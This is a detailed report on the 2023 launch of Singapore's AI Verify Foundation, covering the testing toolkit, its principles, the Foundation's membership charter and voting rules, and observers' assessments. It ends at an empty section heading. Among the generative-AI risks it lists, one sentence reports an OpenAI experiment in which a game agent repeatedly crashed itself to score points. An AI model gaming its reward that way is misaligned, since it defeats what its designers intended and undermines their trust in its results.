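# The launch of the AI Verify Foundation at Asia Tech x Singapore 2023

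## What Singapore released and announced in June 2023

AI Verify is a voluntary framework and software toolkit for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems against governance principles such as fairness and transparency. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state body that promotes and regulates Singapore's communications and media sectors, built it and began piloting it in May 2022. On 7 June 2023 the government released AI Verify as open-source software, which anyone may use, change and redistribute. The same day it launched the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit body, to develop AI Verify and build a community around AI testing. IMDA wholly owns the Foundation, according to *Singapore expands its AI governance approach to include generative AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

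The launch took place at Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG), a yearly technology event that IMDA organises with the events company Informa Tech. The 2023 edition had an invitation-only summit on 6 and 7 June and a trade exhibition from 7 to 9 June. Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, made the announcement at ATxAI, the summit's AI conference.

### From guidance to a pilot

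By June 2023, Singapore had been issuing guidance on AI for four years. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2024) dates the first edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework to 23 January 2019 and the second to 21 January 2020. The framework gave companies practical, non-binding advice on using AI responsibly. It mentioned testing as an example of good governance but, as Lai and colleagues point out, came without a testing tool. A company that followed the advice had little evidence to show customers beyond its own account.

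The AI this guidance addressed mostly sorted cases into categories or predicted numbers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) calls it "traditional AI", as distinct from generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound.

Teo announced the next step, AI Verify, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos on 25 May 2022. IMDA had developed it with the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, and offered it as a "minimum viable product", with just enough features for early users to try it and comment. *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), a press release from the ministry MDDI, lists ten participants that had already tested it or given feedback, including Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines.

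*Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2022) describes several aims of the pilot. IMDA wanted to learn whether the toolkit worked on a wider variety of AI systems and to begin building an industry consensus on acceptable performance. Over the following year, more than 50 companies showed interest, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and the bank UBS, but the launch documents don't give the number of completed tests.

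### The announcement of 7 June

Teo (2023), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, argued that safeguards help adoption. In Teo's comparison, brakes, speed limits and seatbelts give road users confidence, and shared standards could do the same for users of AI. Teo said the government could not develop those safeguards alone, and that opening the code would bring in system developers, solution providers and researchers, whose expertise would yield new and better testing tools. IMDA put the code on GitHub that day, according to the timeline in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The AI Verify Foundation gives the licence as Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets companies build the toolkit into products they sell.

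Seven organisations joined as premier members, the upper tier, which guides the strategy and the development roadmap of AI Verify. They were:

- IMDA itself;
- Aicadium, an AI company that belongs to Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investor;
- Google;
- IBM;
- Microsoft;
- Red Hat, an open-source software company that IBM owns;
- Salesforce, which sells business software.

Teo named only the six companies in the speech, which is why some accounts give six premier members and others seven.

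General members make up the lower tier. Early ones included Adobe, DBS, Meta, the Chinese AI company SenseTime and Singapore Airlines. Versions of the official press release give different totals. *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, as posted by Microsoft, gives "more than 50", while PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), dated 7 June, gives "more than 60". Neither version explains the difference, and both refer readers to the Foundation's website for the full list.

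Two of the premier members, Google and Microsoft, had given feedback on the toolkit before the pilot. The toolkit also included premier members' open-source software, as the legal blog Data Protection Report noted in its post on the launch. It used IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn for fairness, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for robustness, and a Salesforce library for explainability. IMDA put such tools behind one interface and tied them to a list of principles.

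### What the toolkit checked

The 2022 pilot had eight principles, and the June 2023 version had eleven. IMDA kept the original eight and added security, data governance, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. The table combines the pilot's list, from the article *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency* on the OECD's AI policy site, with the definitions in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023).

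| Principle | What it requires | In the 2022 pilot | Technical test in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People whom the system affects receive appropriate information about it | Yes | No |
| Explainability | The company can assess which factors led to a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | The system performs consistently, and an outsider can obtain the same results | Yes | No |
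| Safety | The system does not harm people, and the company reduces known risks | Yes | No |
| Security | The company protects the system and its data from unauthorised access or change | No | No |
| Robustness | The system withstands attacks and copes with unexpected input | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unintentionally | Yes | Yes |
| Data governance | The company manages the quality and origin of its data | No | No |
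| Accountability | Identifiable people and structures answer for the system | Yes | No |
| Human agency and oversight | People can oversee and control the system at the right points | Yes | No |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits people and the planet | No | No |

In a technical test, software measures a model and its data. In a process check, the company documents whether it has followed a good practice, such as assigning human oversight. Process checks covered all eleven principles, but technical tests covered only three, so an AI Verify report's findings on the other eight, including safety and security, relied entirely on what the company could document about its own conduct.

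### From model to report

The sample report, dated 6 June 2023, shows what came out at the end. It concerns a made-up firm, ABC Company, and a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. A user would have gone through these steps:

1. The user installed the toolkit on the company's own computers. The model and the data never had to leave the company, which matters when the data concern bank customers or the model is a trade secret.
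2. The user loaded the trained model as a file, along with a test dataset that contained the correct answers.
3. The user chose settings, such as the personal attribute on which to test fairness (gender, in the sample), and ran the technical tests. The software fed data to the model and examined what came out. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, which documents a later version, uses the term "black-box testing" for this approach, because it does not depend on the model's inner workings.
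4. The user worked through 85 process checks, answering "Yes", "No" or "Not applicable" to each. A "Yes" meant that the company held documentary evidence.
5. The toolkit compiled the results into a report, which the company could share with managers, customers, business partners or regulators.

ABC Company's report is 71 pages long. It has 32 "Yes" answers, 29 "No" and 24 "Not applicable", with a comment on the possible risks of each group of missing practices. The company could do the assessment itself or bring in an outside assessor. If it did the assessment itself, readers had to trust that the documents behind the "Yes" answers were adequate.

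Version 0.10, an early public release, had seven test components. Three dealt with explainability, two with fairness and two with robustness. The AI Verify Foundation describes them in its documentation and package listings:

- *SHAP Toolbox* measures how much each feature (an input such as income or age) contributes to the model's predictions. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.
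- *Accumulated Local Effect* measures how predictions shift as the value of one feature moves up in small steps, and plots a line for each feature.
- Partial Dependence Plot also measures the effect of a feature's value, by taking the model's average prediction at each value.
- Fairness for Classification compares how often a model that sorts cases into categories is right or wrong for different groups of people.
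- Fairness for Regression compares the errors between groups for a model that predicts a number, such as a salary.
- *Image Corruption Toolbox* measures how accurate a model remains on images with added noise, blur, altered contrast, rain, fog or snow, at five levels of severity.
- *Robustness Toolbox* measures accuracy on data that the software has altered to mislead the model. It adds heavy noise until the model makes a mistake, then removes as much noise as it can while the mistake persists.

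On ABC Company's mock model, accuracy fell from 50% on the original data to 26% on the altered data, and the report suggested training the model on noisier examples. This result should be treated with caution because credit models use tabular data, and the Foundation's documentation warns that the Robustness Toolbox is mainly for images and that its results on tables are not well tested.

To illustrate the fairness tests, suppose a hiring model screens 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women and picks 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. On this measure, a fair model would have a gap close to zero.

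A different measure can give a different result for the same model. Suppose the invented model also picks 8 unqualified men and 6 unqualified women. Unqualified people then make up 8 of the 48 men and 6 of the 36 women it has picked, which is one in six of each group. This share is called the false discovery rate, so the gap on this measure is zero. The toolkit had a decision tree to help users choose a measure that suited their purpose, and the sample report uses the false discovery rate together with one other. Two companies with identical models could therefore correctly report different gaps, so readers would need to check which measure was used before looking at the number.

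### No pass mark, and other limits

Sources differ on whether the toolkit set a pass mark, but most of the evidence suggests that it did not. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), a leaflet from the month of the launch, says that AI Verify did not define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". Businesses determined their own benchmarks during the pilot. IMDA hoped to start collecting an industry consensus on thresholds, among other things, so it probably had none to impose. Data Protection Report also found no mandatory tolerance levels in the June 2023 version. However, Lai and colleagues list "thresholds for acceptable values" among the contents of the pilot's testing framework, which suggests that there was a pass mark.

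The sample report gives a gap close to 0% as the ideal for fairness, but recommends no further action if the company considers its gap negligible and acceptable. The toolkit would have reported the invented hiring model's 20-point gap, and the employer would have decided whether that was too large. In the report's summary, tests that "failed to complete" are those where the software did not finish running, regardless of how well the model performed.

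This made AI Verify a tool for disclosure. A company could use it to back up a claim about its system, and an outsider could compare the claim with the result. IMDA acknowledged that a system that had gone through every test might still be unsafe or biased.

The toolkit also covered a narrow range of systems. Its technical tests worked on most tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) and on images. They handled only supervised-learning models, which learn from examples with known answers, and among these only classification models, which assign a category, and regression models, which predict a number. They could not test generative AI, including large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been public for six months by then, and Teo began her speech with it before releasing the toolkit. The Foundation set out to fill the gap in generative AI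 testing with later tools.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

The government's first response to that gap was a policy paper, the AI Verify Foundation's *Generative AI*, which IMDA and Aicadium wrote together. Teo told the conference on 7 June that its release was that day, while Lai and colleagues date it to 5 June. It sets out six risks:

1. Mistakes and "hallucinations". Models give false answers that sound convincing, such as wrong medical advice or invented stories of sexual harassment. Any flaw in a widely used model can pass to every product that developers build on it.
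2. Privacy and confidentiality. Models can memorise pieces of their training data and reproduce them. Users can also give secrets away, as Samsung employees reportedly did when they pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.
3. Disinformation, toxic content and cyber-threats. Researchers at the security company Check Point produced a complete attack, from the phishing email to the malicious code, using only plain English prompts.
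4. Copyright. Developers train models on vast amounts of material from the web, some of it under copyright, and the law on imitating an artist's style is unclear.
5. Embedded bias. An image generator drew "African worker" as people in ragged clothes and "European worker" as happy and affluent.
6. Values and alignment, meaning the difficulty of giving an AI system instructions that capture what people want. In one experiment at OpenAI, an agent playing a game crashed itself again and again because doing so earned points.

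The two organisations proposed that policymakers work in six areas: accountability, data use, model development and deployment, independent evaluation, safety and alignment research, and the public good. For example, developers could publish standard information about a model, similar to a nutrition label, covering its abilities, its limits and the type of data behind it. A shared responsibility framework, modelled on those used in cloud computing, would divide responsibility for safeguards between the model's developer and the company that builds a product on it.

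In their paper, IMDA and Aicadium conceded that "many gaps in coverage" remained in AI Verify. They also said its tests would not carry over to generative AI, because those tests depend on having a correct answer. Software can count a credit model's errors by checking its predictions against whether borrowers defaulted, but a request for a poem or a summary has no single correct answer, and judging the result often takes a person. Developers were each using their own benchmarks, and IMDA and Aicadium called on governments to help standardise them and to draw on open-source developers for new tests.

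The two organisations advised caution on legislation, arguing that technical tools and standards had to be ready before regulation could work and that heavy restrictions on open-source models could hold back innovation by limiting collaboration and access. The fact sheet that accompanied the launch stated that Singapore did not currently intend to introduce general AI regulation.

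## What the Foundation set out to do and who decides in it

IMDA set up the Foundation so that companies and researchers would help build the testing tools that were still missing. IMDA owns the Foundation, but a committee of premier members, each with one vote, steers its work. On paper, the founding companies could outvote IMDA on that committee and rewrite its rules. They could not take control of the Foundation, because premier members have no rights in it under company law.

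### Three missions

The AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* page lists three missions, each of which implies a different kind of work:

1. Foster a community that uses and develops testing frameworks, code, standards and best practices. Much of this is software work. In the launch fact sheet, which Microsoft posted with the press release, IMDA encouraged contributors to write plugins, which are add-on components such as a new fairness test. It also suggested building frameworks for particular sectors on top of the toolkit.
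2. Create a neutral platform for sharing ideas and working together on testing and governing AI. This means hosting projects and discussions among competitors, such as Google and Microsoft, and between companies and the government.
3. Nurture a network of advocates who spread AI testing through education, outreach and marketing. The Foundation collects accounts from companies that have used the toolkit. Its form asks which system they tested, what problems they had and whether they would recommend AI Verify. Teo called the premier members "our ambassadors" in the launch speech.

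In the press release, the third mission ended with "education and outreach". The current charter and website also include "marketing", which the Foundation either added later or left out of the press release.

### The membership charter

Under its membership charter, the AI Verify Foundation has two tiers of members, premier and general. An organisation joins either tier by signing a membership agreement, and the charter prevails if the two conflict. Only premier members have votes on the Governing Committee. The charter has no criteria for choosing between applicants for premier membership.

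Neither the charter nor the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions a membership fee, so they don't show whether a vote costs money. The charter leaves members' benefits and responsibilities to the membership agreements, which probably also set out any fee.

Each premier member appoints one representative to the Governing Committee, and the representatives elect a chair. The chair may appoint more people to the committee, but they cannot vote, and neither can observers, guests or the Foundation's staff. The committee gives guidance on strategy, product development and membership, and promotes the Foundation's work.

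The Foundation aims to work by consensus. When the committee needs a vote, these rules apply:

- At least two-thirds of the premier members' representatives must be present. This is the quorum, and without it the committee may talk but not decide.
- A decision at a meeting needs a majority.
- A decision by electronic vote, without a meeting, needs a majority of all representatives. A member who does not reply therefore has the same effect as one who votes no.
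- The chair has a casting vote if the committee cannot resolve a tie.
- A change to the charter needs two-thirds of all the premier members' representatives, however many attend.

The committee can hold open meetings, but its proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise. So outsiders have no regular way to learn how a member voted or how often the committee votes.

The charter also provides for a technical committee, which the Governing Committee will form "at an appropriate time". The Governing Committee will decide who sits on it and what it does. The current text still uses the future tense, so it is unclear whether the technical committee exists.

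The charter is undated. Its amendment rule and clause on the technical committee match the version on the AI Verify Foundation's website in August 2025, but the text in force at the launch may have differed. The vote counts below apply the current rules to the founding members.

### Who the premier members are now

The Foundation began with seven premier members and now has nine. AWS, the computer maker Dell and the AI testing company Resaro have joined, and Aicadium is no longer a premier member.

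The exact dates of these changes are unclear. Amazon's *AWS launches responsible generative AI community in Singapore* includes IMDA's congratulations to AWS on becoming a premier member. The post is undated, but it describes the governance framework for generative AI, which came out in 2024, as "soon to be launched", so AWS had joined before the framework came out. The AI Verify Foundation's FAQ still listed only the seven founders in December 2024, so its lists can be out of date.

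Aicadium was a general member by March 2025. Its statement on the AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say* page is almost the same as its launch statement, except that "a premier member" has become "a member". Resaro (2025) described itself as a premier member in material for a forum that May.

Some of these organisations have ties to one another. The state-owned investor Temasek launched Aicadium in August 2021, according to Global SWF's *Temasek Becomes Singapore Super-Incubator with a Suite of In-House Startups* (2021). Temasek also founded Resaro, so one company with Temasek origins has left the upper tier and another has entered it. IMDA and Temasek are also linked through Russell Tham, whom IMDA's annual report for 2024/25, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future* (2025), names as both IMDA's chairman and Temasek's head of emerging technologies. It would be unwise to count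 either Aicadium or Resaro as fully independent of the state, though these ties do not prove that either votes with IMDA.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat each have a vote. The charter does not limit companies with the same owner to a single vote.

### Counting the votes

Two-thirds of seven is 4.67, so the founding members needed five representatives for a quorum. The table gives the thresholds for the founding and current committees.

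| What the committee wants to do | Votes or members needed in 2023 (seven members) | Needed now (nine members) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting that can make decisions | 5 present | 6 present |
| Pass a decision when only a quorum attends | 3 votes | 4 votes, or 3 and the chair's casting vote |
| Pass a decision by electronic vote | 4 votes | 5 votes |
| Amend the charter | 5 votes | 6 votes |
| Block a quorum by staying away | 3 absent | 4 absent |

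In 2023, five of the seven had no ownership tie to the Singapore state: Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. Together they could have held a valid meeting, passed any decision and amended the charter without IMDA or Aicadium. But all five would have had to attend, because four were too few for a quorum.

The ties reduce the number of separate interests behind those votes. Since IBM owns Red Hat, the five votes belonged to four corporate groups. At a meeting of five, where three votes were needed, IBM and Red Hat could have won a vote with one ally. So could IMDA and Aicadium. If they had acted together, they could also have prevented a quorum or blocked an amendment with one ally.

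By this count, the change to nine members has weakened the state's position. Seven members now have no ownership tie to the state, and six votes are enough to amend the charter, so these companies could amend it even if one of them disagreed. IMDA and Resaro would need two allies to block an amendment. IBM and Red Hat together could still stop the other five companies from amending the charter without the state, since five votes are no longer enough.

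IMDA has also had influence through the chair. Ong Chen Hui chaired the Governing Committee in May 2024, when Ong signed an agreement on safety benchmarks with MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons*. The guest list in IMDA's *ATxAI 2024* (2024) shows that Ong was also an assistant chief executive of IMDA. An IMDA official therefore held the casting vote at that time, although the other premier members had a say in choosing the chair. The charter sets no term of office, and the Foundation's FAQ does not name the current chair.

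A casting vote matters only in a tie. Six representatives can split three against three, while five can tie only if someone abstains. With nine premier members, a tie is possible even at the smallest valid meeting.

### What a vote cannot change

The Governing Committee works within a public company limited by guarantee, registered on 31 May 2023, a week before the launch, according to Scam.SG's business listing *AI Verify Foundation Ltd*. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members do not own it. They promise to contribute a set sum if it closes with debts, and they have powers like those of shareholders, such as changing the company's constitution.

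According to a footnote in the charter, premier and general members are "not constitutional members" of the Foundation and have none of the rights that the Companies Act gives to members of a company limited by guarantee. Their rights come from their membership agreements. IMDA is the sole owner, so it is presumably the Foundation's only member under company law.

The five companies could have amended the charter to change the quorum or the procedure for electing a chair, but the charter covers only the relationship between the Foundation and its industry partners. It does not list the budget, hiring staff or appointing the Foundation's directors among the committee's responsibilities. The business listing shows eight officers but does not name them.

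If the five had voted to postpone a test that IMDA wanted, the vote would have been valid under the charter. But as the owner, IMDA could probably have replaced the directors or changed the Foundation's constitution, and the companies would have had to rely on their membership agreements. Open conflict would have hurt IMDA too, since it had set up the Foundation to attract these companies' expertise. Because the committee's proceedings are confidential, outsiders might never hear of such a dispute.

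The Foundation's staff answer to the company and have no vote on the committee. Shameek Kundu is the executive director. According to the OECD's profile, *Shameek Kundu*, Kundu previously helped build an AI testing business at the start-up TruEra and was group chief data officer at Standard Chartered, one of the banks that tried AI Verify before the pilot. The OECD lists Kundu under "Government".

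### "Set" or "guide"

The documents from the launch do not agree on how much power the premier members would have:

| Document | Who steers | Strategy | Product roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo's speech | The Foundation | "set" | "set" |
| Press release, main text | Premier members | "guide" | "guide" |
| Press release, fact sheet | Premier members | "set" | "set" |
| Charter | Governing Committee | "providing guidance" | "setting the direction" |

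Teo's version is compatible with full control by IMDA, since IMDA owns the Foundation. The fact sheet gives the premier members the most power. Rajah & Tann's *Ensuring the Responsible Use of AI*, a July 2023 note to the law firm's clients, repeated the fact sheet's statement that premier members "will set" the strategic directions and roadmap.

The charter is the better guide because it contains the rules that members agree to. It gives the committee an advisory role on strategy and apparently a stronger one on the product. The stronger role is uncertain because the phrase about setting the roadmap's direction is part of a clause that begins with "providing guidance". The committee may choose what the Foundation builds next or only advise on that choice. The footnote and IMDA's ownership fit the weaker reading, but the voting rules would be oddly detailed for a purely advisory body.

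### The code rules

The Apache 2.0 licence also limits control over the roadmap, because anyone can take the code and develop it differently. Contributors must submit new code under this licence, and the Foundation must release its code under it too. Users do not have to publish their changes, but when they redistribute the software, they must keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed.

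The Apache licence also covers patents. A contributor who holds a patent on a technique in the contributed code gives users permission to use that technique. Without this permission, a company could donate a test to AI Verify and later demand payment from everyone who ran it.

Each contribution needs a Developer Certificate of Origin, a signed statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code. People outside the Foundation can contribute too, and the process must bind both them and their employers to the licence. Employers often own the code their staff write, so an employee's consent alone might not be enough.

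The toolkit's technical documentation is under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, so anyone may copy and adapt it, including commercially, if they credit the source.

Members own the intellectual property they create with the Foundation's code. This suits companies that want to sell AI testing products or services. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, a collection of statements from the launch, IBM said its AI governance platform fully supported the framework, and Aicadium said it was committed to developing third-party testing labs.

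If the premier members took AI Verify in a direction that IMDA disliked, IMDA could develop its own version from a copy of the code. A company that disliked IMDA's choices could do the same, but the Apache licence does not cover trademarks, so it would not give the company the right to call its version AI Verify.

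## How observers judged the industry-membership model

Most published opinion on the Foundation's membership model is favourable, but much of it comes from people whose organisations belonged to the Foundation or worked with Singapore's government. Academic researchers have been more cautious, but they mainly ask whether voluntary testing is enough and have written little about member companies' influence over the Foundation.

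### The case for involving companies

Supporters argued that in 2023 nobody yet knew enough about testing AI to write good rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an explainer from the pilot period, says the toolkit had no pass mark because AI, its uses and the methods for testing it were changing so quickly. IMDA planned to develop thresholds for particular contexts as more companies used the toolkit, so it needed their experience before it could define a good result.

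Lee Wan Sie, IMDA's director for trusted AI and data, applied similar reasoning to regulation in June 2023. In CNBC's *Singapore is not looking to regulate A.I. just yet*, Lee said the government wanted to learn from industry how companies were using AI before deciding whether to do more, and that regulation might come later. Lee also said that the government of a small country might not have all the answers, and that a regulator who wants to enforce a rule "must know how to do it". For example, a law requiring fair lending models would be hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure fairness. Lee thought companies might eventually use AI Verify to show compliance with certain requirements. Lee was defending the policy of IMDA, which owns the Foundation.

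Other members of the government made the same case. At the launch, Teo said that effective safeguards would "take time and good research to discover". *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience* (Goh, 2023) reports that Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong acknowledged in November that the government knew no more about AI than people in the technology industry. Lee thought Singapore had to gain experience with AI and learn its pitfalls to regulate it well.

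Four people outside the Singapore government also spoke in favour, each with some connection to the Foundation, the government or the market for AI:

- Haniyeh Mahmoudian was an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot and an advisory member of the US National AI Advisory Committee. Mahmoudian told CNBC that policymakers' ideas about AI can differ from what happens in business, so a toolkit with input from industry benefits both sides. DataRobot was a member of the Foundation by June 2024, according to Business Times' *Shaping robust governance of AI* (2024), an abridged speech by Teo.
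- Stella Cramer headed the Asia-Pacific technology group at the law firm Clifford Chance. Cramer described Singapore as a safe place for companies to test and launch technology with regulators' support. The firm works with regulators on guidelines and also advises businesses, so it probably had a commercial interest in Singapore's appeal to technology companies. Clifford Chance's *Singapore to shape the future of international AI standards* (2023) adds that the work on tools and standards might prepare the ground for effective regulation.
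- Elham Tabassi was chief of staff of the Information Technology Laboratory at NIST, the US government's standards institute. Chia (2023), in *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*, quotes Tabassi's remarks at the launch conference. Tabassi saw an immediate need for guidance on how to verify AI models and document the checks, and expected the Foundation's shared knowledge to help. NIST had no product to sell, but it was a partner of Singapore's on AI governance, according to MCI (2023), a July 2023 parliamentary answer from Teo's ministry, then called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI).
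- Kathy Baxter was principal architect of ethical AI practice at Salesforce, a premier member. Baxter said at the conference that the Foundation would bring more parties into the discussion of AI principles, so that decisions would not fall to "the same handful of individuals". This describes the Foundation's discussions better than its votes, since only premier members can vote.

### What the members said

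IMDA published a statement from each of the six founding companies at the launch. All six praised the project, but they offered different things:

| Company | Speaker | Argument | What the company offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aicadium | Liu Feng-Yuan, vice president for business development | AI is spreading quickly through business, government and daily life, so it must be robust, fair and safe | Work on technical audits and third-party test labs |
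| Google | Michaela Browning, vice president for government affairs and public policy in Asia-Pacific | The Foundation will promote transparency and accountability | General support for its mission |
| IBM | Colin Tan, general manager of IBM Singapore | Businesses will adopt AI widely only if its results are accurate and trusted | Support for AI Verify in IBM's AI governance platform |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith, president and vice chair | Practical resources help organisations build governance and testing processes | Praise for Singapore's leadership, but no specific contribution |
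| Red Hat | Guna Chellappan, general manager of Red Hat Singapore | Open-source work can produce testing frameworks that the community trusts | Help with the adoption of such frameworks |
| Salesforce | Kathy Baxter | Open source gives everyone a level playing field and lets companies share what they learn | Collaboration with governments, industry and society |

IMDA issued these statements as an annex to its press release. No company named a test it would write, a number of engineers it would assign or a deadline. Launch statements rarely include such detail, so they are poor evidence of how much the companies intended to contribute.

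Some general members were more open about their business reasons for joining. In statements the AI Verify Foundation collected, the software company Amdocs said it planned to build the toolkit into its services and promote it in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the United States. Another company expected the Foundation's tools to reduce the time and cost of bringing products to market. The bank DBS, which had worked with IMDA on earlier projects, hoped to "help shape the emerging initiatives in this space".

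The general members also include organisations with different interests. Changi General Hospital, a public hospital, wanted to work on testing for healthcare. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, called for rigorous third-party testing throughout a system's life. IFPI, which represents more than 8,000 record companies, used its statement to defend copyright, on which musicians and AI developers often disagree.

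### Support with conditions

Such a partnership could serve both public and commercial interests, because the government wants trustworthy AI and companies want people to trust AI enough to use it. More cautious supporters asked what the model would need to work.

The Future of Privacy Forum thought AI Verify would probably need greater recognition and adoption to succeed. That depended on its cost, whether companies could be persuaded of its value, and how well it fitted with regulation abroad. The open-source release made the software free, but companies still had to pay for staff time. Fit with foreign rules matters because Singapore is small and, in the Forum's view, more likely to follow international rules than to set them. A company that sells in several countries has more reason to run Singapore's tests if regulators elsewhere accept the results.

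*AI Verify Foundation*, a December 2023 article by the non-profit research body Tech for Good Institute, is more enthusiastic. It calls the Foundation's role "pivotal" and recommends that governments and industry cooperate. The institute acknowledges the toolkit's limits but treats them as a reason to open the code to outside experts, whose support it considers critical.

*Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) gives the most detailed academic assessment. It places approaches to AI governance on a spectrum from industry self-regulation, through co-regulation and quasi-regulation, to direct regulation. It classes Singapore's approach as quasi-regulation, in which the government influences business conduct through guidance and voluntary codes that are not legally binding.

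Allen and colleagues see several advantages in this for Singapore. It can avoid rules that clash with those of the United States, the European Union or China, whose technology it imports. They think IMDA's dual role as regulator and promoter has probably helped it work collaboratively. They also stress that Singapore's government can legislate quickly if it sees a need. A voluntary code may therefore carry more weight there than in a country where companies expect new laws to take years.

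This is one reason to doubt that other countries could copy the model with the same results. Allen and colleagues leave open whether it would work in larger economies or under different regulatory cultures. They say it is too early to tell whether it will succeed in Singapore. They also say the lack of strict regulation "raises questions about long-term accountability", especially for generative AI, and suggest adding stronger accountability measures.

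A comparison of generative AI governance in Canada, China, the European Union, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States found that Singapore covered the testing of models well and was the only one of the six to deal fully with toxic output. But it had significant gaps in five of the fifteen areas compared, including users' rights and control. This is consistent with a policy built around testing tools, which can measure a system's behaviour but do not give the people it affects a right to challenge a decision.

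The three researchers worked at Singapore Management University and declared no competing interests. Singapore's Ministry of Education funded the research. The university has links with industry, including a series of AI governance roundtables held with Microsoft, a premier member of the foundation.

### The doubts

On 6 November 2023, the member of parliament See Jinli Jean asked Teo's ministry how the government would ensure that companies with AI-driven business models, such as platform companies, joined the Foundation. See also asked about a channel for consumers to report irresponsible uses of AI, and about "tripartism" in setting rules for AI at work. Tripartism is Singapore's practice of having the government, employers and unions settle workplace issues together.

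In its written reply, MCI (2023) gave no plan for enrolling platform companies. It described AI Verify as voluntary and said that technical standards for responsible AI were still at an early stage. It pointed to existing bodies for complaints, naming the Ministry of Manpower or the national fair employment alliance for discrimination at work, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore for banking and insurance.

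The ministry suggested that unions could use AI Verify as a basis for talks with employers, but it did not commit to a tripartite approach to rules. It noted that X0PA.ai, an online recruitment and human resources platform, was an early user. A union could use AI Verify this way only if the employer had run the tests and agreed to share the report. The law did not require employers to do either.

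In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (2025), Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, credits the country with going beyond policy papers with AI Verify. But Harjani finds it unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough for the riskier uses of AI.

One of Harjani's concerns is that people may deliberately attack AI systems. Much of the debate on AI governance deals with unintended harm, such as bias, but someone who tricks a self-driving car or a face-recognition lock could cause serious damage. The 2023 toolkit's robustness tests only partly covered such attacks.

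Harjani also raises job losses. In February 2025, DBS said it would cut about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as it adopted AI, while creating about 1,000 AI-related jobs. AI Verify's technical tests do not address this kind of harm, since a fair, robust and explainable model can still replace workers.

Direct criticism of the membership model is hard to find. Harjani does not mention the Foundation, and See wanted more companies to join it. Allen and colleagues question the accountability of Singapore's voluntary approach as a whole, but do not accuse the Foundation's members of a conflict of interest. There seems to be little published work on companies' influence over the Foundation or civil society's role in it. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence that the model works well, because the Governing Committee's proceedings are confidential and outsiders have little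 to examine.

### Where the views part

Observers differ on who steers the Foundation. Baxter emphasises wide participation. BGA, an advisory firm that connects businesses with regulators, gives companies a larger role. In its statement to the Foundation, it welcomed a chance for them to shape how "AI technologies, testing, and regulation are co-developed". Allen and colleagues describe a government that brings companies together around the need for action and expects them to work out what to do. In their reading, IMDA still leads, but the plan seems to be for the companies to become more active. None of these observers discusses what would happen if IMDA and the companies disagreed.

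Expectations of the members also differ. Teo wanted their expertise to produce new and better tests, while the Future of Privacy Forum was more concerned with whether companies would use the toolkit. A company could do only one of these, or join and do neither. The charter does not require members to write code or run tests, although their membership agreements might. See's question also raised the problem that a voluntary body may not attract the companies whose AI most affects workers and consumers.

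Observers mainly disagree about whether voluntary testing is enough without an AI law. In a 2024 speech published by the Business Times, Teo conceded that AI Verify was "by no means a perfect tool" but argued that existing laws already dealt with many harms. For example, employers remain accountable under fair employment guidelines when they use AI to hire, and the offence of threatening to share intimate images covers deepfakes. Teo considered regulation necessary but insufficient, and had no immediate plans for a general AI law. Allen and colleagues think more enforceable rules could help keep AI in line with ethical standards, and Harjani doubts that Singapore can keep its relaxed approach.

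Voluntary testing still had support in 2026. Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026) summarises a closed-door discussion in March with participants from IMDA, Amazon, OpenAI, TikTok, universities and trade groups. The paper presents AI Verify as a way to build trust without a legal requirement. It notes that laws give companies a clear reference point and help government agencies coordinate, but can reach too far or become outdated.

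Lee Wan Sie's argument for waiting depends on regulators not yet knowing how to check compliance, so it weakens as testing improves. Teo's argument could still hold once they know how, because it depends on whether existing laws cover the harms that AI causes.

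## What the record since 2023 shows

The Foundation has many more members than in 2023 and has run joint projects that tested real AI applications. There is much less evidence that outside programmers build its software, or that companies have changed their products because of its tests. As of November 2026, Singapore had no general law requiring companies to test their AI.

### Who writes the code

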